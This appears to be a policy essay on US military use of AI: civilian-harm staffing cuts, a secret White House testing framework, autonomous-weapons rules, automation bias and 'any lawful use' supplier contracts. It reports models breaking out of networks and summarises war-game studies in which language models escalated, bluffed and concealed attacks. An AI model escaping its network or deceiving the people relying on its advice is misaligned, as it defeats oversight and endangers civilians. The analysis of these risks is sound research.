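In 2022, a year after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian deaths. It placed specialists in the commands and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress then wrote into law. These specialists help commanders map hospitals, schools and water plants, predict how an attack would affect people nearby, and learn from past strikes. In AI targeting, they help both prevent and detect errors, because they have a reason to question a targeting record that nobody else has questioned.

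Hegseth's department moved to close the centre and the related policy office in early 2025. The law still requires a centre, but that does not guarantee it will be fully staffed. At Central Command, the civilian-harm team reportedly fell from ten people to one while AI took over some of its work.

Hegseth publicly justifies such changes by appealing to lethality. In September 2025 he told generals and admirals that American forces "don't fight with stupid rules of engagement". A commander could agree with that and still want someone to check whether a building has become a school. A better defence of the changes is that software may well compare thousands of records with new pictures faster than ten people can. But the analysts were also a check on software, and a second program trained on similar data may repeat the first one's mistakes.

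### The White House talks with companies

On 4 August 2026, White House officials met executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss government review of frontier models before launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). The talks had some urgency because models had broken into outside systems. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy while companies pitched ideas that would allow federal contracts to continue.

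The framework is voluntary, and officials finalised it that month without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Semafor reported that the evaluations concern cybersecurity and that officials want the most powerful models 30 days before release, whereas Coleman (2026) wrote in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that officials encouraged companies to share models as close to release as possible. Coleman also reported that the framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and modify. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered.

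Critics say the secrecy compares poorly with the public testing of medicines and cars. A Semafor columnist replies that the science of testing these models is so new that the government has little to hide yet. If the columnist is right, the framework is not sinister, but it is a weaker safeguard than its supporters hope.

It covers only part of the problem for military use. A hacking test might show that a model tends to break out of the network it runs on, which matters a great deal if that network is classified. It would not show a commander whether the model detects that a target file is ten years old. A plan that officials were considering in May came closer to testing for military use. It would have made the Pentagon safety-test models for federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

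Officials also disagree about who should do the testing. The White House told CAISI to delete its announcement of the May agreements, stop communicating with the public and stay out of interagency meetings, KEYT reported. Some officials would rather use the National Security Agency, which has the clearances to test on classified networks but is part of the Pentagon, the customer for the models. CAISI, since renamed, also has a problem with independence. Its staff have recently had to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

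### Measuring the gap

"Outpacing" can mean that deployment is growing faster than safeguards, or that there are too few safeguards. Four measures would help distinguish the two.

1. **Time to field against time to test.** The Pentagon's target for fielding a new model is 30 days after release. The test office's new "agile" projects aim to answer a question within a year. On paper, then, fielding could be twelve times as fast as testing. In practice fielding can take months, as it did for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon does not publish release and fielding dates for each model on its classified networks.
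2. **Testers and money against systems.** By January 2026 the test office had about 3.8 programmes per civilian post, up from 3.0, and its requested share of research and testing money had fallen by four fifths. This is the best evidence of a widening gap, although it concerns major weapons in general and leaves out the services' own testers.
3. **Share of systems under independent oversight.** On the fast track it was about 14 per cent in February 2026. Without an earlier figure for comparison, that establishes a low level but not a decline. Nobody has published the share for frontier models.
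4. **Share of deployments with an incident record.** The Pentagon has published neither the number of deployments nor the number with a record.

The argument's first premise, that deployment outpaces safeguards, is therefore well supported for testing capacity and plausible for speed. Nobody outside the department can check it for incident records. Test quality has not obviously collapsed. DOT&E judged 16 of 26 tests adequate in fiscal 2025, a proportion similar to that of the previous nine years, but that fiscal year ended only four months after Hegseth's order.

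### The case for faster fielding

Defenders of the Pentagon's course can point out that existing rules, from the law of armed conflict to Directive 3000.09, already partly cover AI. But the directive concerns autonomous weapons, and Maven proposes targets to people. The law sets a standard for the strike, but a commander cannot allow for how often a model overlooks an old date when nobody has measured that error rate.

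They can also argue that delay gets people killed. In November 2025 Hegseth announced that he wanted more "acquisition risk" in exchange for less "operational risk", Defense News reported, meaning the department should accept more failed purchases so that fewer troops fight without good equipment. This is a serious argument, and it also applies to safety tools. If new software would catch half of all outdated target records, the military would carry out strikes without that check during a year of testing.

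The test office also wants shorter cycles. Its annual report calls for combining the tests that contractors, developers and operational testers now run separately, partly because faults cost less to fix early. GAO had criticised the Pentagon in December 2025 for policies that fail to involve testers early. So hardly anyone is defending the old pace, and the dispute is over whether a much smaller office can test faster. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former defence officials said the cuts could speed up fielding but risked losing independent oversight. Early involvement also requires more staff, because testers who join at the design stage stay with the programme longer.

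DOT&E's scrutiny appears to have been worthwhile. Of the 11 systems whose combat effectiveness it could assess in fiscal 2025, it found four effective, four partly effective and three not effective. The sample is small, but the seven systems that fell short would have had the same problems without the tests.

### A monthly update and a year-long test

Suppose a targeting system uses a language model to summarise files, the supplier sends a new version on the first of each month, and a full test takes a year. Testers who start on version 1 in January report the following January, when troops are receiving version 13 and version 1 has been out of use for eleven months. Extra staff alone would not solve this. Even if a new team started testing each version as it arrived, its report would come a year later, and troops would always be using a version whose test had not finished.

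The department could freeze the model instead. Troops would wait a year for version 1, then use it for another year while testers worked on version 13. Their model would always be one to two years old, with faults the supplier had already fixed in newer versions.

Splitting the test would work better. Once a year, testers would examine the whole system, including the map, the data feeds and the officers working under time pressure. Each month they would run only the new model through 2,000 past cases with known answers. If the old version missed an outdated record in 40 cases and the new one in 60, the testers would have good reason to hold back the update, because two equally good versions would differ by that much only about one time in twenty. With 200 cases, the same error rates would produce four misses and six, which would be almost no evidence that the new version is worse.

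Replaying old cases does not show whether officers check the new version less carefully because it writes more fluently. To test this, the department could send the update to one headquarters first, plant proposals with known errors during an exercise, and count how many the officers catch. If they catch fewer than before, the department can go back to the old version. All of this could fit within the Pentagon's 30-day target if someone has already collected the 2,000 cases and has the authority to hold the update.

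## Human control over the use of force

The safeguard that the military mentions most often is that a person decides. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, commanders describe AI as support for the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, and say that people keep control of those steps. How much protection this gives depends on what the rules require of that person and on how people respond when software gives them an answer. One test would be to plant errors in an exercise and count how many the officers catch.

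### Two standards

The American standard comes from Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then the deputy defense secretary, issued in November 2012. It requires designers of the Pentagon's autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Biden administration revised the directive in January 2023 and kept those words. Garamone (2023) reported in an official news story, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the directive's core was unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities.

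Neither version defines "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government white paper in which officials defend this flexibility, arguing that the right level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. That is reasonable, since a crew defending a ship against a missile has seconds to decide, while a planner choosing a bridge to bomb next week has days, and a rule that required the same judgment from both would be useless to one of them. But the flexibility also means that outsiders can rarely show that the Pentagon has broken the standard.

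Judgment is also a looser requirement than control. As the Congressional Research Service explains, people have to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with appropriate care and within the law, but nobody has to steer it or press a button for each target. A commander can make all of the required decisions before launch.

Many states and campaigners want "meaningful human control" instead. No treaty defines the phrase. The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, popularised it and later listed what such control should include. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the weapon, its purpose and the surroundings, and should be able to judge and intervene in time. Somebody should be accountable afterwards.

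In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract test with two conditions. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, including facts that would change their minds. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person to understand the system and accept moral responsibility for what it does. An automatic gun that keeps firing at soldiers who have raised their hands fails the tracking condition, even if an officer switched it on after careful thought.

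A commentary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls the word "meaningful" too vague and proposes "mindful" instead, to stress deliberate, conscious judgment. Mindfulness also seems hard for an inspector to measure. Britain uses a third phrase, "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

Both main standards are therefore vague, and they differ mostly in when a person has to know enough about the use of force. Sound judgment before launch can satisfy the American standard. Meaningful human control, on most accounts, also requires someone to understand the particular attack and its surroundings.

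### The Pentagon's review and its exceptions

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by what the operator does. A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if the operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model.

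Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches an area for rocket launchers and attacks any it finds. Such a drone is autonomous and has to pass through the following steps.

1. **Approval to develop.** The undersecretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must all agree. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. If the drone can't finish an attack within the intended time and area, it must break off or ask an operator. Lawyers complete a preliminary review.
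2. **Building and testing.** The Army tests the drone in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts.
3. **Approval to field.** The undersecretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research. The three officials now want evidence instead of plans, including test results, trained operators, a clear way to switch the drone off and a full legal review. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.
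4. **Later changes.** If a new version has substantially different algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, so that it falls outside the earlier approval, the Army must go through both approvals again.

The three officials can refuse approval, and one branch of the directive's flow chart ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system." The review therefore always delays a weapon, may change it, and can stop it.

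All semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, though they still undergo the ordinary testing and legal checks. The same is true of operator-supervised weapons that defend a base, a crewed ship or vehicle, or a deployed drone, provided that they target objects such as incoming missiles and not people. It is also true of autonomous devices that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or anything that is not a weapon system.

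The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Gubrud (2015) objected to an almost identical waiver in the directive's first version. He objected more strongly to its exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, which he thought authorized weapons meant to kill people. Congress has since tightened the rules a little by requiring the Pentagon to notify it of every waiver, explain any change to the directive within 30 days, and report each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

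The public learns much less. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed a lethal autonomous weapon. The public therefore cannot tell how many proposals, if any, the three officials have rejected.

In a June 2026 White House memorandum, President Trump ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the cases below use the 2023 text. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes a letter in which Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, warned that a rushed rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths.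 Gallego added that host countries might then close their bases or airspace to American forces. That prospect, he argued, would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. According to Arms Control Today, a Senate committee wants to write the standard into law and spell out parts of it.

### Three cases

Jamming might cut the radio link to a drone after its pilot has picked out a military truck. If the drone is 500 metres away and flying at 100 kilometres an hour, software steers it for the last 18 seconds. Under the directive, the drone is semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the truck and the definition includes guidance in the final approach. It probably also meets the test of meaningful human control, because the pilot saw this truck in this place. Nobody could call off the attack if a bus pulled up beside the truck, but many ordinary missiles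 can't be called off either.

If the truck disappears under some trees and the software looks for another of the same model, the drone is behaving as an autonomous weapon, because a model of truck is too broad to be a specific target group. A drone with this mode might differ from one without it by a single line of code, but it would need senior approval, and it would be much harder to argue that it is under meaningful control, since no person has seen the second truck or what is next to it.

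Even specialists struggle with this boundary. In *Defining Autonomy*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande state that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", but later state that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

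An officer's approval of a machine's targets can also be cursory. In a 2024 investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, Yuval Abraham reported that Israeli officers in the Gaza war often spent about twenty seconds on each person marked by the Lavender system, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew that the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examine each target independently.

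At an error rate of 10 percent, a list of 1,000 people would include about 100 by mistake, and checking that a target is male would catch few of those mistakes. There is no meaningful human control unless someone has examined the evidence earlier. If another analyst has already spent an hour on each file, a final check of twenty seconds may be adequate.

Directive 3000.09 places few constraints on software that recommends targets for an officer to approve. Such software is arguably not a weapon system, which would put it outside the directive. If the Pentagon did count it as part of a weapon, the officer's approval would make that weapon semi-autonomous and exempt it from senior review. The law of armed conflict still applies, and an officer who approves a strike without adequately verifying the target may violate it, but no senior official has to review the arrangement beforehand.

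Bondar and Mande want to close part of this gap by extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that can select targets and direct the force without an operator. This would cover a future system that sends its chosen targets straight to the drones. It would still not cover the case of the officer with the list, because an operator does intervene, however briefly.

In the third case a commander sets the criteria and lets the system run. Armies have a practical reason to want this. Bondar and Mande estimate that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone occupies three to six people, so a force with thousands of drones soon runs out of operators. For example, a commander might send twenty drones over an empty stretch of desert for an hour to attack any radar that emits the signal of an enemy air-defence battery. These drones are autonomous weapons and need both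 approvals, which they could well receive because the commander has decided where, when and why to use force, and against what.

Some advocates of meaningful human control would accept this too, since the area is small and empty, the time is short and the target is military by nature. They would object if the commander widened the area to include a city, extended the hour to a week, or replaced the radar signal with "vehicles used by fighters". The last change matters particularly with a frontier model, which can accept criteria in ordinary words. An engineer can measure a radar signal, but the commander can only guess from past tests which vehicles the model will count as used by fighters.

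The directive therefore requires the most of the commander in the desert, who may exercise excellent judgment, and the least of the officer with the list, who may do little more than click. It classifies weapons by whether a person selects the target, which does not determine how well that person chooses.

### What models do in simulated crises

An officer with plenty of time may still receive bad advice. Researchers have tried to learn what advice language models would give by having them play national leaders in a crisis.

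The early work is now mostly of historical interest. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes simulations in which eight copies of the same model ran eight fictional countries for fourteen turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to full nuclear attack. The study tested five models in three opening situations: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five escalated to some degree, often through arms races, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. GPT-4-Base was the most violent, and in one run it accompanied a full nuclear attack with the sentence "I just want to have peace in the world." OpenAI had not trained this version to follow instructions or avoid harm, so no sensible armed force would take advice from it.

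In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with human experts, which Rivera's team had not done. They gave teams drawn from 214 national-security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The models and experts agreed on a good deal, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario significantly affected their answers. The results barely changed when the researchers told a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, so a general would learn little from such a model about how an unusual opponent would act.

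In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used later models and a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once. The models chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to thermonuclear launch, which were described in words without numbers to show their severity. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

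Payne found that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not hold the models back, although all-out nuclear attack remained rare. When threatened, the models escalated more often than they complied. They sometimes reduced their violence, but none chose accommodation or withdrawal. They also bluffed, signalling peaceful intentions while preparing an attack.

Deadlines seemed to change the models' behaviour greatly. Against the other models, Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three quarters with one. It had looked passive, but it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when time was running out. These results come from very few games, since each model played its rivals only twelve times. The deadlines also came with particular crises, such as a contest over resources, so the type of crisis may explain part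 of the change.

The game provides only limited evidence about a staff tool, because Payne cast the models as national leaders, one of them with a taste for risk, and every game ended with a winner. A model that has learned from countless novels and strategy games might play to win in that setting but not when an officer asks it to summarize three options. Payne also had no human players for comparison, and he warns that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. The games don't measure how often a commander would follow the advice, or how often Maven's summaries contain mistakes.

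The games do identify faults to look for in a real tool. If a deadline can reverse a model's behaviour, a staff officer who adds "we have two hours" to a question may get different advice without realising why. A model that never chooses withdrawal in a game may also leave it off a list of options, and a tired commander might not notice. To test for these faults, the Pentagon could give the same crisis to forty planning teams, half with the model and half without, and compare their plans. It would have to repeat the exercise from time to time, because newer models than those Payne tested might do better or worse.

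### What people do with machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject good advice because it came from a machine. Either can lead to a mistaken strike or a failure to strike when one was warranted.

Horowitz and Kahn tested both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's, and could change their answer after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also mattered.

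This result is relevant to the Pentagon's effort to give a chatbot to 3 million people, because a short course might move many of them from ignorance to the stage at which Horowitz and Kahn found the most overtrust. But their participants were members of the public, who had no training in identifying aircraft and faced no consequences for a mistake.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found a stronger effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In a simulated drone mission, participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a randomly generated opinion. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their decision in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance. The researchers had made the images hard to remember,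 so participants had good reason to doubt themselves. An officer with a satellite picture still on the screen would have less reason to do so.

Wrong suggestions from an AI can mislead even experts, although experience helps. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced graded about 80 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

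Machine advice can also reduce errors, and some of the best evidence comes from breast cancer screening. In a trial of more than 80,000 women in Sweden, radiologists working with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 when two radiologists read each scan in the usual way (Lång et al., 2023). False alarms did not increase, and the radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do. If a targeting tool improved the checking of a thousand files by as much, it would save lives, and refusing to use it would be hard to defend. The American government similarly argued in a 2018 white paper that automated identification can let weapons strike more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

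The Swedish radiologists had important advantages over a targeting staff. Unlike cancer, an enemy will try to fool the software by putting up decoys and hiding launchers in barns. Doctors also usually learn later whether a suspicious spot was cancer, so they can measure the tool's accuracy and correct it. That is harder after an air strike, when the evidence may lie under rubble in hostile territory.

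Deferring to a machine is sometimes reasonable. If an officer is right eight times in ten and a tool is right nine times in ten, the officer will do better on average by always accepting the tool's answer than by relying on their own judgment. But an officer who always accepts the tool's answer is no safeguard against its errors. To catch those errors, the officer usually needs information that the tool did not use.

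### Whether a human decision contains the risk

The claim that a person decides, and that the risk is therefore contained, needs four premises:

1. The person has enough time to examine the proposal.
2. The person has information that would reveal an error.
3. The person has the skill to recognise it.
4. The person is free to refuse.

Even if all four are true, "contained" is a strong word, because officers who caught 80 of the 100 mistakes on the list of 1,000 would still approve 20 wrongful strikes.

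Commanders can make the first premise true more often than discussions of machine speed imply. American forces in Iran struck about 340 targets a day. A final ten-minute check of each would take 57 hours of work, or about seven officers on eight-hour shifts, far fewer people than fly the missions. Gary Corn, a former senior military lawyer at the Pentagon, told CNN that the question is how fast you choose to "run with scissors", and for most planned strikes commanders do have that choice. The premise is false when a missile is about to hit a ship, and the directive's exemption for defensive weapons reflects this. Targets that appear without warning and soon vanish fall somewhere in between.

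The second premise is the weakest. The officer usually sees the same records that went into the software, so an error in them can distort both the software's output and the officer's judgment. According to the UN investigators, the Americans did not do enough to verify or update their intelligence about the school site in Minab. An attentive person with an outdated file can approve a terrible strike in good faith. A summary may make this worse by leaving out a doubt that an analyst had noted. The directive requires that relevant staff be able to audit a weapon's data sources, but that rule does not cover software that the Pentagon does not treat as part of a weapon.

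Evidence on skill is mixed but more hopeful. Horowitz and Kahn found less overtrust among people who knew AI well than among those who knew a little, and the experienced radiologists resisted bad suggestions better than the beginners. Training can probably help if it includes practice on cases where the tool is wrong. Relying on training alone is risky, however, since Patriot crews were in the loop both times the system shot down a friendly aircraft in 2003.

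Experiments reveal least about the fourth premise, because laboratory volunteers aren't under military command. American troops have a duty to disobey a clearly unlawful order, but a doubtful recommendation from a computer seldom meets that standard. Officers have to explain the delay if they reject a recommendation, and can blame the system if they accept it and the strike goes wrong. One of Abraham's sources in Israel described constant pressure from superiors to supply more targets. Analysts whose job is to look for civilian harm are best placed to resist such pressure, but by one account US Central Command has only one left.

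## Whether the law or the supplier should set the limits

The companies that build frontier models, like officers, might refuse, and they have claimed a right to rule out whole kinds of use in advance. Defense Secretary Hegseth set out to end it in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January 2026. He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

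The wording has varied since. OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" and Google to "any lawful government purpose", while the Pentagon described its eight May agreements as covering "lawful operational use". All three phrases seem to mean that the military may use a model for anything the law does not forbid, even if the supplier's usage policy forbids it.

### What the standard permits

Under this standard, staff can ask a model to rank bombing targets, plan a raid or search a captured phone. The law of armed conflict still applies to any strike that follows. Defense One (2026) reads the strategy as requiring a use of AI to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general. A company could not, for example, require two people to examine each target. The requirement hardly matters for unclassified work, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other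 AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), so the dispute is mostly about classified networks.

Some of the rules that determine what is "lawful" are much easier to change than others. Only Congress can change a statute, and no president can waive the Constitution. But a president can quickly rewrite an executive order, and the Pentagon can change or remove the limits in its own directives.

When the government uses a model, its own lawyers are often the only people who decide whether the use is lawful. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains how little a supplier can do if it disagrees. Under an ordinary federal contract, the supplier usually has to keep working and file a claim, which may bring it money months or years later. Press reports suggest that many of the frontier deals are instead "other transaction" agreements, a flexible form of contract outside the main purchasing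 rules. Under these, a company has only the remedies it negotiated. If a developer's model reaches the troops inside another contractor's product, as Claude did through Palantir, the developer's terms with that contractor may matter more than its terms with the government.

Objecting is also risky for suppliers. In the June memorandum, Trump ordered agencies to end contracts and subcontracts with companies that show a pattern of acting against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

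### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's argument rests on democratic accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress, the Senate confirms the defence secretary, and a military court can try an officer who gives an unlawful order, but nobody elected the head of an AI company. In his memorandum, Trump attributes public trust in the armed forces to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process to the troops. On this view, a supplier that forbids a lawful operation interferes with that chain without answering to anyone in it.

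People who welcome one company's limits may dislike the next company's. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, has said that in 2022 he declined an emergency request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, because he did not want his company to be complicit in a major act of war. He made that decision as a private citizen, during a war between other countries.

Soldiers cannot depend on a tool that may refuse. A senior Pentagon official warned in March that models could halt during combat if contract restrictions were breached, according to iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says* (2026). A headquarters might, for example, use a model to sort radio intercepts during the rescue of a downed pilot. If a filter mistakes the words "kill the guards" for a forbidden request and blocks the answer, the staff may have minutes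 to find another way to sort them. They could plan around a refusal they knew about, but not one the supplier had introduced in an update the night before.

Suppliers also know less than commanders. A request to trace a phone may concern a kidnapper or a journalist, and a company that sees the request probably lacks the file that would show which. The Pentagon still wants the companies' advice, and the contract records Biddle obtained show how much it expects them to influence its use of their technology. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

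Even some critics of the department accept part of this case. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) to private companies making wartime decisions that are the responsibility of states. Her objection covers both targeting recommendations and guardrails.

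The dependability argument is much stronger against an off switch than against a written ban. If a contract excludes a use from the start, commanders know this before they plan anything, and no model stops working halfway through a rescue. The Pentagon could therefore agree to a short list of excluded uses while insisting that no supplier be able to switch a model off.

### Location data from a broker

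Critics reply that a promise to obey the law offers little protection where there is no relevant law, or only an old one. OpenAI's contract cites the Fourth Amendment of 1791, the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 and Executive Order 12333 of 1981. Old laws can still cover new technology, as when judges applied the Fourth Amendment to mobile phones. But they may fail to protect people who were safe mainly because watching them took too much work, since AI can reduce that work.

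Location data is the best example. A phone app records where its user goes, and the developer sells the records to a broker. The broker's file has a number for each device, with times and coordinates but no names. A device that spends every night at one house and every weekday at one office nearly always belongs to one person, whose name is in a property register. A model can combine this with the buyer's other records and write a profile of that person's religion, illnesses and friends. If an analyst needs two hours for each profile, a million of them would take a thousand analysts about a year. A model could finish far sooner, and so cheaply that the expense would no longer protect people from being profiled.

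The military already buys such data. Jake Laperruque (2026) writes in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one user in a hundred was American, the data covered nearly a million Americans. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking required a warrant, but the executive branch has never publicly explained how buying the data fits with that ruling, and no independent court has examined the practice. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* states flatly that mass analysis of bought data is legal, though "untested" would be more accurate. The difference hardly matters under an "all lawful purposes" contract, because the government's lawyers decide first what is lawful and the people whose data was bought never find out.

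Trump's June memorandum offers little protection against purchases that the government considers lawful, because its ban covers only "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasts the ban with the lack of such restrictions in his earlier directives. Small Wars Journal ranks the language among the clearest civil-liberties commitments in any American AI policy, though with weak means of enforcement.

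A contract can improve on the law, and OpenAI's partly does. The version first published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for monitoring under some constraints. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google protested, and a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. On 2 March OpenAI announced added terms that bar the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans at home. Under the same terms, the Pentagon understands this to rule out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with commercially acquired personal data.

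On an ordinary reading, that forbids the million profiles. But Laperruque and Tillipman both worry about the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Special Operations Command might buy the prayer app's file to find one militant abroad and have a model profile every device in it. That would produce profiles of Americans even though nobody had set out to watch them.

The meaning of "surveillance" can also shift. Laperruque writes that the government has long maintained that the word covers collecting data but not searching data it already holds. Astral Codex Ten describes nearly the opposite habit, in which officials call building a database "gathering" and use "collecting" only for searching it. If officials can choose between these usages, they can describe either step as something other than surveillance. OpenAI's explicit mention of the "use" of bought data makes that harder, and defining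 "surveillance" in the contract would make it harder still.

### A weapon that selects its own targets

No American statute forbids autonomous weapons as such, a point Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) made in a July letter to Hegseth, citing the Congressional Research Service. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports a proposal to keep people in charge of lethal force, but the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) was still a bill on 8 December. An autonomous weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians would break the law of armed conflict, but one that can, and has passed the Pentagon's review, is lawful, so a contract for "all lawful purposes" covers it.

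OpenAI's contract bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department's Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human *judgment*, which a commander can exercise before launch. The clause excludes very little if the Pentagon's lawyers distinguish judgment from control, as many diplomats do, and repeats an existing department rule if they treat the two as the same.

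That rule could change, since Trump ordered a new version of the directive. OpenAI says its contract refers to today's laws and policies, so a later change would not loosen it. But in the published text, only the sentence that requires testing includes a date (25 January 2023), while the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without one. An unpublished clause may settle this, but Tillipman is right that outsiders cannot judge OpenAI's promise without the full agreement.

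OpenAI has a better, technical argument. It supplies its models only from the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone, and it holds that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on such a device. This is a real barrier where jamming cuts the radio link, but less of a barrier if the model is used before launch. A commander could ask a model in a data centre to turn "vehicles used by fighters" into a list of shapes and movements, load the list onto twenty drones, and let their own narrow software find and attack matching vehicles. Lawyers could then dispute whether the model had "independently" directed the weapons.

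### What each company agreed to

OpenAI has published parts of its contract. Press reports have described Google's terms, but little is publicly known about xAI's. The table compares the limits that are public.

| Limit | Does it add to existing law? | Who can check? | What happens on breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with bought data | Yes, if "surveillance" includes searching | OpenAI's filters and cleared staff | OpenAI may end the contract |
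| OpenAI: no service to the NSA or other Pentagon intelligence agencies without a new agreement | Yes | OpenAI, in part | The same |
| OpenAI: no directing of autonomous weapons where the rules require human control | Little or nothing | OpenAI's filters and cleared staff | The same |
| OpenAI: no high-stakes decisions where the rules require human approval | Little or nothing | OpenAI's filters and cleared staff | The same |
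| OpenAI: cloud only | Yes | OpenAI | OpenAI may end the contract |
| Google: no mass domestic surveillance, and no autonomous weapons without human oversight | In words, but Google has no veto | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI: no limit made public | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI advertises three red lines, against mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The third is the weakest in the published text, because the limit applies only where existing rules already require a person's approval. The exclusion of intelligence agencies may matter more than any of the three. Laperruque calls the exclusion meaningful but asks whether an NSA analyst on a joint task force could use the system anyway, or get a colleague from another office to run the request.

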